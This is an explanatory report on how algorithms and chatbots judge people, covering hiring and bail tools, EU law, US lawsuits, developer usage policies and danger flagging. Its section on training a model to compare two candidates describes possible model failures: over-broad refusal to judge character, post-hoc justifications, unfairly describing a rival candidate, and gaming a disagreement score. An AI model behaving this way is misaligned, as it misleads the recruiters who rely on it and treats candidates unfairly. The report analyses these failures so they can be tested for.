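The data problems are harder to compare. A judge who moves from a city to a quiet county may expect too much crime at first, but she can notice the difference, while a tool keeps giving the same scores until somebody tests it locally. A recruiter may be impressed by a confident manner, which is a poor guide to performance, but she can also consider other things. One advantage of a model is that its target is written down. Researchers could show that a healthcare model predicted cost when it was supposed to identify need, but they would have found it harder to show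 that an administrator had confused the two.

An adviser who talks to a student may learn that she is about to move and see that tutoring is pointless, but only if the adviser asks. A model that estimated the outcome of each available kind of help would also meet the first objection, if its assumptions held. Wang and colleagues accept such repairs but note that the repairs require more data or stronger assumptions, and make the system less like the simple one that developers advertise.

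Whether the objection about appeals holds depends mainly on the institution. A defendant can usually appeal against a judge's decision, but most job applicants can't appeal against a recruiter's. The time spent on appeals also depends on how many people appeal. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications and automatically rejects 9,000. Reading every application for five minutes would have taken about 830 hours. If a tenth of the rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the company spends 300 hours and still saves time. If a third appeal, it spends 1,000 hours, which is more than reading every application would have taken.

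The comparison with humans therefore weakens the case for automatically presuming against these systems, but it doesn't show that the developers' claims are right. A court that waits for perfect evidence before adopting a better tool may keep jailing people whom the tool would have released. It would be reasonable to require evidence that the tool improves on whatever it would replace, including a simple published rule, and to require judges and recruiters to justify their own methods too.

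### What legitimacy adds to accuracy

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison between automated systems and individual humans. It argues that institutions rarely let one person make an important decision however they like. They require rules, records and chances to object, because people are biased and their reasoning is hard to examine. A developer who replaces the person and also removes these protections can't justify doing so by pointing to those flaws.

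Notice is the first of these protections, because people can't object to a judgment they don't know about. Clear rules also tell people in advance how they will be judged. Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that scraps its minimum driving age and licenses anyone with a low predicted risk of an accident. An age limit of 16 is crude, but a family can plan around it. In West Dakota, parents can't tell when their child will be allowed to drive, so they don't know when to buy a car or whether they can move somewhere without a school bus.

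Reasons let the person being judged check the decision. As the previous section described, a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict, and the same is true of people. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, argues that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable". Stating a reason commits the institution to something others can check. If an employer says that it rejected an applicant for lacking a licence, she can show that she has one, whatever happened in the recruiter's mind or inside the model.

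An appeal can correct for facts that the system had no way to record. In Arkansas, an assessor filled in a form that determined how much home care a disabled person would get. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but a human reviewer who met the person would have seen at once that it was misleading.

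Other appeals challenge the standard itself. An applicant may accept that she has a two-year gap in her employment but argue that it shouldn't count against her. Correcting her file won't answer that complaint, so someone accountable must have the authority to change the rule. According to the chapter, programmers may settle an ambiguous policy while turning it into code, and a decision made by software can seem to have been made by nobody. Wang and colleagues add that when governments buy a tool, they often don't notice that they are handing policy to a company.

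American courts have accepted less than this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that a judge had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing even though the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, provided that it did not determine the sentence and that they received written warnings about its limits. The defendant could check the answers that went into the score, but not how the company had weighed them.

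These protections can make a decision more accurate, but they also serve other purposes. Even a system that predicted rearrest perfectly could leave a defendant with no way to argue that the state should not jail people for what they are predicted to do.

Sometimes an institution can stop judging people once they meet a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for university places or research grants, in which everyone who meets that standard has an equal chance. An institution that uses such a lottery accepts that nobody can reliably rank the people who qualify. Lotteries are a poor fit for bail decisions, because defendants with similar cases have a strong claim to the same treatment.

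### The same rejection everywhere

Wang and colleagues hold hiring to a lower standard than bail, partly because a rejected applicant can try employers with other criteria. That reason is weaker if, as Creel and Hellman worry, employers all buy the same model.

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so almost certainly no one is rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they reject the same 200 people. Each employer still has an error rate of 20%, and the total number of wrongful rejections is still 2,000, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would see no difference.

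A shared model can lead many employers to turn down the same person, even if its rule isn't arbitrary. Ten employers might adopt a defensible view of merit that gives great weight to unbroken employment. All ten would then turn down someone who spent three years caring for a parent, even though other reasonable employers would reject that standard. Disagreement between employers used to give such people some protection.

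Buying from different companies may not restore it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. In the cover-letter experiment described earlier, models from several companies also showed similar taste, tending to favour the same writers.

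Shared models can also hurt employers. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment. When firms judge independently, one may spot a good applicant whom another has missed.

People were shut out in similar ways before AI, for instance when most employers required a degree. Nobody has measured how often the same applicants fail everywhere because of a shared model. The closest thing to a real example is an allegation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes five people who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through the software company Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview. Long runs of rejection are common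 in a weak job market, and employers set their own requirements, so the rejections alone don't show that the software was responsible.

### What European law prohibits and requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some judgments of people, however accurate they are. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers social scoring, meaning systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personality. The ban applies if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is out of proportion to what they did. A landlord who refused tenants because a system had rated them poorly as online shoppers could fall under it. A lender who uses repayment records to decide on a loan is much less likely to.

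The Act also bans AI predictions of whether someone will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Its preamble says that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and lists nationality, debt and type of car among the facts that are not enough on their own. This is close to the philosophical objection to bare statistical evidence. The word "solely" makes the ban narrow, so police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Tools that estimate reoffending partly from someone's criminal record will usually fall into the high-risk category, which the Act regulates but doesn't ban.

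That category also includes systems that screen job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which they must report. People affected by certain important decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

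The Act comes closest to requiring construct validity in its rules on data. Developers have to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that trains on supervisors' ratings would have to acknowledge that it treats them as a measure of performance. The Act does not specify how much evidence the company needs for that assumption, and most developers of hiring and reoffending tools are allowed to assess their own compliance. A company could report how accurately its tool predicts ratings and say little about whether the ratings measure merit.

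### Workday and Eightfold

The United States has no comparable federal law, so applicants have relied on older laws against discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley and other applicants say that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, treating the use of Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported.

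On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Under that law, Workday could be liable for its own conduct even if its customers were not. One plaintiff may argue that the tools use signs of medical leave, such as employment gaps, as a stand-in for disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

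Lin has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its software considers only job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In late August the two sides were still gathering evidence. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes a May ruling that lawyers may be able to keep some of Workday's bias tests confidential, although the plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying data on how the tools performed.

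In such a case, a tool's validity matters only after the plaintiffs show that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. For race, sex or disability, the defendant can then argue, much as the rule in *Griggs* allows, that the work requires the screening, and a validation study would be the natural evidence. For age, federal law requires the defendant to show only that the screening was based on a reasonable factor other than age. If a tool rejects every group at the same rate, the defendant doesn't have to show that it predicts anything, so a company could pass this test even if it chose applicants by lottery.

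Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another company that sells hiring software, in January 2026. Their case doesn't depend on discrimination. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* says that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Eightfold's reports also label some applicants a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

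If the law applies, applicants must be told that a report exists and agree to it. They must also receive a copy before an employer rejects them because of it, and be able to dispute mistakes. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold replies that it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency, and doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports. A judge heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case later that summer.

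The 1970 law also requires reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a report. That plainly covers a wrong job title, but it is less clear what accuracy would mean for "introvert" or a score of 2.5. According to marketing quoted in the complaint, Eightfold trains its score on outcomes such as who got interviews, offers or hires. "Success" may therefore partly mean resembling the people employers already choose, and an applicant would not change that definition by correcting every fact in her file.

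Some legislators have tried to make companies show more than this. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, which starts in January 2027, mainly requires notifying people and disclosing information.

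## Specifying what a language model should do when asked to judge someone

A law that requires companies to notify people when a model has judged them doesn't specify how the model should judge. For general-purpose chatbots, developers mostly decide that themselves when they choose which answers to reward in training.

Suppose a charity is hiring a finance manager and has two finalists. Leila found that her last employer was overcharging clients. She gave the invoices to a journalist, which broke her confidentiality agreement. Owen found similar overcharging at his firm. He told his manager, kept the matter confidential as he had promised, and stayed on after the firm refunded only the clients who complained. A recruiter gives both files to a chatbot and asks, "Which of these two candidates has more integrity?"

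Someone who thinks integrity is mainly the courage to expose wrongdoing will tend to pick Leila, and someone who thinks it is mainly keeping one's word will tend to pick Owen. A developer could train the model towards at least five kinds of answer. With made-up figures, they might look like this:

| Target | Answer to the recruiter | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a named outcome | Leila has a 1.5% chance of a misconduct finding within three years and Owen has 2%, which is too close to call | Choosing a different outcome |
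| Apply the charity's rubric | Leila, by 6 points to 5 | The trustees' weights, or whether the law protected her disclosure |
| Report how informed people divide | 45% choose Leila, 35% choose Owen and 20% think the files don't settle it | Who counts as informed |
| Serve a stated goal | Leila, if the charity wants to catch accounting problems early | The financial controls the charity already has |
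| Abstain | Neither, because the files don't settle it | Accounts from people who worked with each candidate |

A developer can require equal treatment of groups of all five targets, so it is not a separate target. For instance, none of these answers should change if the two candidates swap names.

### Forecasting a named outcome

To forecast, the model has to replace "integrity" with something an employer will record, such as a formal finding of financial misconduct. The developer can then train it on the squared error between its forecasts and what past employees did. The forecasts are faulty if they are miscalibrated, or if they are the same for people whose files show different risks. The recruiter's choice of outcome can reverse the answer. If the charity cares most about leaks of confidential information, the forecasts might be 10% for Leila and 3% for Owen.

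Rare outcomes make the training signal weak. Suppose 2% of finance managers have a misconduct finding within three years. A model that gives every manager a 2% risk has an average squared error of 0.0196. A model that correctly gives a fifth of managers a 6% risk and the rest 1% is much more useful, but its error is only slightly lower, at 0.0192. With records of only a few hundred managers, chance could easily hide the improvement.

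A low error also would not show that the model can recognise integrity. An embezzler whom nobody catches has a clean record, so the model may learn to favour people who hide their misconduct well.

### Applying the charity's rubric

The charity's trustees could write down what they mean by integrity, and the model could score each candidate and cite the evidence. Suppose the trustees allow up to six points for acting against wrongdoing and up to two for keeping commitments. Leila gets 6 and 0, while Owen gets 3 and 2, so Leila wins by 6 to 5. If the trustees allow up to four points for commitments instead, Owen gets 3 and 4 and wins by 7 to 6. The model makes no mistake in either case, and the trustees are responsible for the weights.

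The model should also check whether the rubric depends on a fact that neither file contains. Many countries protect some whistleblowers from being held to a confidentiality agreement, often depending on factors such as whom they told first. If the rubric exempts protected disclosures and Leila's was one, she gets full marks for commitments and wins under either set of weights.

To train this behaviour, graders would compare the model's scores with the trustees' own scores for sample candidates, and check every citation against the file. They could count two errors named by Castleman and colleagues. An "unjustified selection" picks the weaker candidate, and an "unjustified abstention" fails to choose when one candidate is clearly stronger. An invented or irrelevant citation would also be an error.

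Since a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict, training could produce a model that decides on other grounds and then finds quotations to support its verdict. The rubric also has a flaw that training wouldn't fix. Someone who has worked honestly for 20 years at an honest firm scores zero on the most heavily weighted item, because they have never had any wrongdoing to act against.

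### Reporting how informed people divide

If the trustees have no settled view, the model could describe the disagreement. A developer might ask 200 experienced auditors and finance managers to read files like these, and train the model to predict how they divide and why. The model would be wrong if it reported 60% support for Leila when 45% of the panel chose her, or if it left out a reason that many of them gave.

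The percentages need careful interpretation even before training starts. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forced choice. Letting the panel answer "not settled" removes much of the forced-choice effect. Asking some members again a month later would roughly show how much of the variation comes from lapses of attention.

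A model could do well on this measure without reading the files closely. If most contested questions divide people fairly evenly, the model can always report a fairly even split and add that some people value courage while others value loyalty. A tester can catch this by changing the facts. If Owen had taken a share of the overcharged money, nearly all of the panel would judge against him, and the split the model reports should shift by the same amount.

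Someone must also decide who counts as informed. One option is to let the judges determine how much weight each of them gets. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) does this to score AI models, not people, on traits such as kindness without ground-truth labels. Models compare one another's answers, and a model whose answers score well gets more weight as a judge. The method assumes that the model that best shows a trait is also best at recognising it.

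Weighting judges by how much they trust one another can work against an open-minded minority. Each judge's final weight is the trust it receives, and trust from judges with more weight counts for more. Suppose judges A and B think alike, and each gives 45% of its trust to A, 45% to B and 10% to C. C gives 20% to A, 20% to B and 60% to itself. A and B end up with 40% of the weight each, and C with 20%. If C had given A and B only 10% each, the same share each of them gave C, and kept 80% for itself, it would have ended up with a third. On a panel of auditors, a majority who prize discretion could reduce the influence of colleagues who admire whistleblowers in the same way.

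### Serving a stated goal

The charity may care about integrity mainly because it wants to protect its donations. The model could then predict what would happen if the charity hired each candidate, and recommend the one who would best protect the donations. If two people already have to approve every payment, the choice may make little difference to losses, and the charity could choose on other grounds.

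The training signal would be the measured results of many hiring decisions, ideally with some recommendations varied at random. A recommendation is wrong if hiring the other candidate would have led to a better result. The measure can still fail to capture what the charity wants. If the charity counts how many accounting problems its finance manager reports, a manager who reports dozens of trivial ones will look like a success.

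A model rewarded for getting the right person hired may also learn to describe the other candidate unfairly. To prevent this, the developer could require the model to keep its recommendation separate from its descriptions. For example, "Hire Leila if you want problems reported early" is a claim about consequences and doesn't imply that Leila has more integrity than Owen, the other candidate. Owen could accept it without feeling accused of dishonesty.

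### Declining to choose

A model that abstains could tell the recruiter that the files don't settle the question, suggest what to ask each candidate's former colleagues, and leave the verdict to the trustees. Training a model to abstain is fairly simple when answers can later be marked right or wrong. As with the threshold for detaining a defendant, how confident the model should be before it answers depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and an abstention scores zero, the model does best by answering only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

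Nobody will ever grade the answer about Leila and Owen, so the developer has to reward abstention directly, using cases that reviewers agree are unsettled. The model may then learn to abstain whenever someone asks about character, even if one candidate was recently convicted of fraud. The developer may be slow to correct this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of three goals for its models' behaviour, and declining to judge is legally safer than calling someone dishonest.

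Abstention can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model picks the stronger candidate when that candidate is a man but abstains when the stronger candidate is a woman. It never picks a weaker man over a stronger woman, but it denies women verdicts they deserve. Castleman and colleagues count such an abstention as "over-assessment" of the weaker candidate. A tester can compare how often this happens to each group.

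Passing the question to a person improves the answer only if that person has better information or the authority to decide. The trustees have that authority, but a recruiter with ten minutes and the same two files has no more information than the model.

### Alignment among people who disagree about values

The philosopher Iason Gabriel considered how to choose between targets like these in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Because people hold different moral beliefs, he argued, developers should look for principles that people can still accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. He discussed three ways to find such principles: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society; and combining people's views through voting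 or deliberation.

Under the second method, people who did not know whether they would be the recruiter, Leila or Owen would probably want candidates to know about the judgment and be able to correct their files. They would also have reason to fear a chatbot that calls people dishonest on weak evidence. But they could still disagree about whether exposing wrongdoing matters more than keeping a promise, so the method supports having an accountable rubric without determining its contents.

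In a 2025 paper, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that developers must be able to justify an AI system's behaviour to everyone it affects. Their argument is a strong objection to training on users' ratings alone. The recruiter can rate the chatbot's answer, but Owen never sees it, so such ratings train the model to satisfy recruiters.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways for a model to reflect a range of values in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

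- An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. It would explain why some people favour Leila and others Owen. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views acceptable in public debate.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user specifies. It could apply the trustees' idea of integrity today and another employer's tomorrow.
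- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It would pick Leila 45% of the time and Owen 35% of the time.

The last kind is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to judge an individual. If many recruiters asked about Leila and Owen, the answers together would match the panel's. But each recruiter would get only one answer, so Leila's prospects at this charity would depend on chance. Reporting the percentages avoids this by showing each recruiter how the whole panel answered.

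Steering also has an obvious danger, since a user could steer the model towards a bigoted idea of integrity.

### Disagreement that comes from prejudice

Suppose some members of the panel distrust Owen because he is an immigrant. If the model reports that 45% of informed people prefer Leila, it passes their prejudice on to the recruiter as expert opinion. An Overton pluralistic model might even present the prejudice as a reasonable view, because Sorensen and colleagues allow an answer to count as reasonable if large numbers of people agree with it, and many prejudices have been widely shared.

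A report of disagreement doesn't have to include every opinion. The developer can leave out judgments that rest on facts with no bearing on integrity, such as where someone was born. Prejudiced panel members may give respectable reasons for their judgments, but changing the name in the file, as in tests of AI screeners, can reveal prejudice in the group as a whole. If support for Owen is 35% among panel members who see his own name and 25% among those who see a foreign-sounding one, the name accounts for the ten-point difference. The developer can then remove names from the files and collect the judgments again.

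This reply works for the clearest cases, prejudices triggered by a detail someone can change, but not when people disagree about whether the detail is relevant. Some people think a 20-year-old conviction for theft shows something about integrity today, while others think that using it against a reformed person is itself a prejudice. Whoever removes one of these views from the report has taken a side, so the reply gives somebody the power to decide which reasons count.

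OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has the same problem. It says that on contested topics, models should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A popular prejudice is widely accepted but has little evidence behind it, and the rule doesn't specify how to combine the two criteria. The document also tells models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, but a model can apply that to Owen only if it has already concluded that the objection to immigrants is invalid.

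### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers publish two kinds of rules relevant to the recruiter's question: usage policies, which customers must follow, and documents such as the Model Spec, which describe how the model should behave.

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026 sets two conditions for recommendations in high-risk areas. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the customer must tell the person concerned that AI produced it. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary, includes employment, housing and education among these areas. The charity would therefore have to tell Leila and Owen that AI produced the recommendation. The policy has become broader since 2025, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* presented the requirements as applying to consumer-facing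 uses.

The policy describes a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. That is clear enough for a tax return or a diagnosis, but it is much less clear what training would qualify someone to check a judgment of someone's integrity, or how long a review must take to count as meaningful.

Anthropic bars customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to detain, sentence or release early, although it may agree different terms with some governments. It also bars them from using the models to score or rate people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent". The wording leaves open whether notice alone is enough, and whether a sentence such as "Leila seems more trustworthy" counts as a rating. The trustworthiness rule appears in a section on surveillance and criminal justice, but it is general enough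 to cover a parent who asks about a babysitter.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. They also ban classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including social scoring and profiling. Read literally, the ban on classifying people would rule out the recruiter's question and much ordinary help with job references. The policies don't explain how to distinguish acceptable assessment from profiling.

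The fairness rule in OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar cases. In its example, two students called Mike and Maria submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and the model should give both the same mark. The rule is easy to apply there because the proofs are identical. But Leila and Owen did different things, so someone has to decide which differences are relevant before the model can follow the rule.

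By default, OpenAI's rules tell a model to present the main perspectives on a moral question without taking a stance. A business customer can have it argue from a particular viewpoint instead, but no customer can switch off the fairness rule. The charity could therefore have the model use the charity's own idea of integrity, as long as that idea doesn't discriminate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, without mentioning any change to these rules. The August update clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, which could matter here because the recruiter's question is based on the premise that two files are enough to compare two people's integrity.

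OpenAI comes close to requiring its models to abstain on personal decisions. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, OpenAI recommends that the model first tell them that only they can decide, and then offer a question to help them think. A flat "yes" breaks OpenAI's rules. A model might reasonably respond the same way to a parent choosing a babysitter, although the parent has less time to reflect and more need of a list of things to check.

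Anthropic relies less on specific rules. The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* lists values for the company's model, Claude, to weigh, including privacy, fair treatment and people's autonomy, and mostly leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. This approach can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it makes it harder for Owen to predict how Claude will judge him, or to show that it judged him wrongly.

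Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's document. Such tests can show whether a model gives Mike and Maria the same mark, but not whether the document is right about a question on which it leaves the standard open.

### When the model judges its own user

Models also have to make assumptions about the people who use them. Under the Model Spec, a model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, but refuse if the user reveals a harmful purpose. It should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, it should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods but refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting.

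Anthropic's approach partly avoids judging the individual. Its constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response across all of them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals form a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, so Claude should assume good intent and answer. Where the possible harm is extreme, the constitution allows Claude to refuse everyone even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer, so a refusal doesn't imply that the person asking has bad intentions.

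Some judgments do concern one user, such as whether that person is a minor. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signs such as how old the account is and when the person is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get extra safeguards, and adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI had set out its principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025). Anthropic, which requires users of its own app to be adults, said in December 2025 that it was developing a system to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

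Age is a good subject for prediction because a guess can be checked against the person's actual age, and because minors are common. Suppose a tenth of users are minors, and a system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so two-thirds of its flags are right.

Danger to others is different on both counts. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects users who seem to be planning to harm someone, it sends their conversations to human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and the company may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. But very few users are planning anything of the kind. If a share *p* of users are dangerous, and a system flags a share *d* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, then

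harmless people flagged for each dangerous one = f(1 − p) ÷ (d × p)

Suppose one user in 100,000 is dangerous, and the system flags every dangerous user and only 0.1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it flags the one dangerous person and about 100 harmless ones. A developer could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99.9% of users correctly, even though about 99% of the people it flags are harmless. If it catches only half of the dangerous users, it flags about 200 harmless people for each dangerous one it catches. To flag only one harmless person for each dangerous one, even a system that catches every dangerous user would have to flag harmless people 100 times less often.

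Human review helps, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million users are dangerous, and the system flags 800 of them along with about 100,000 harmless users. Reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged dangerous users and 1% of the flagged harmless ones to the police. The police would receive 720 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, and would never hear about the other 280 dangerous people. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 16,800 hours. Reviewers may refer more than 1% of the flagged harmless users, because these are the ones who sound dangerous, such as novelists writing a murderer's monologue.

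A 1% chance of danger can still be worth acting on, depending on the action. Changing the tone of a reply has little effect on a harmless user, while a visit from armed police could do them serious harm. OpenAI uses gentle responses for signs that users may harm themselves. In one of its examples, a user writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and point to a crisis line instead of naming a shop. If the user only wanted to tie down furniture before moving out, the mistake might irritate them for a moment.

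Missing a dangerous person can be far worse than flagging a harmless one. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the suspect's account in June 2025. It had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold. The attack doesn't prove the threshold was wrong, since a lower one would also have sent police to many people who would never have hurt anyone. Outsiders can't estimate how many without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had reviewed.

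Even OpenAI would find it hard to check its reviewers' judgments, because a ban or a police visit can prevent the attack that would have shown those judgments were right. An attack by someone the system never flagged may never be traced to an account. The company can count its flags, bans and referrals, but it will never learn whether it judged most of the people behind them correctly.
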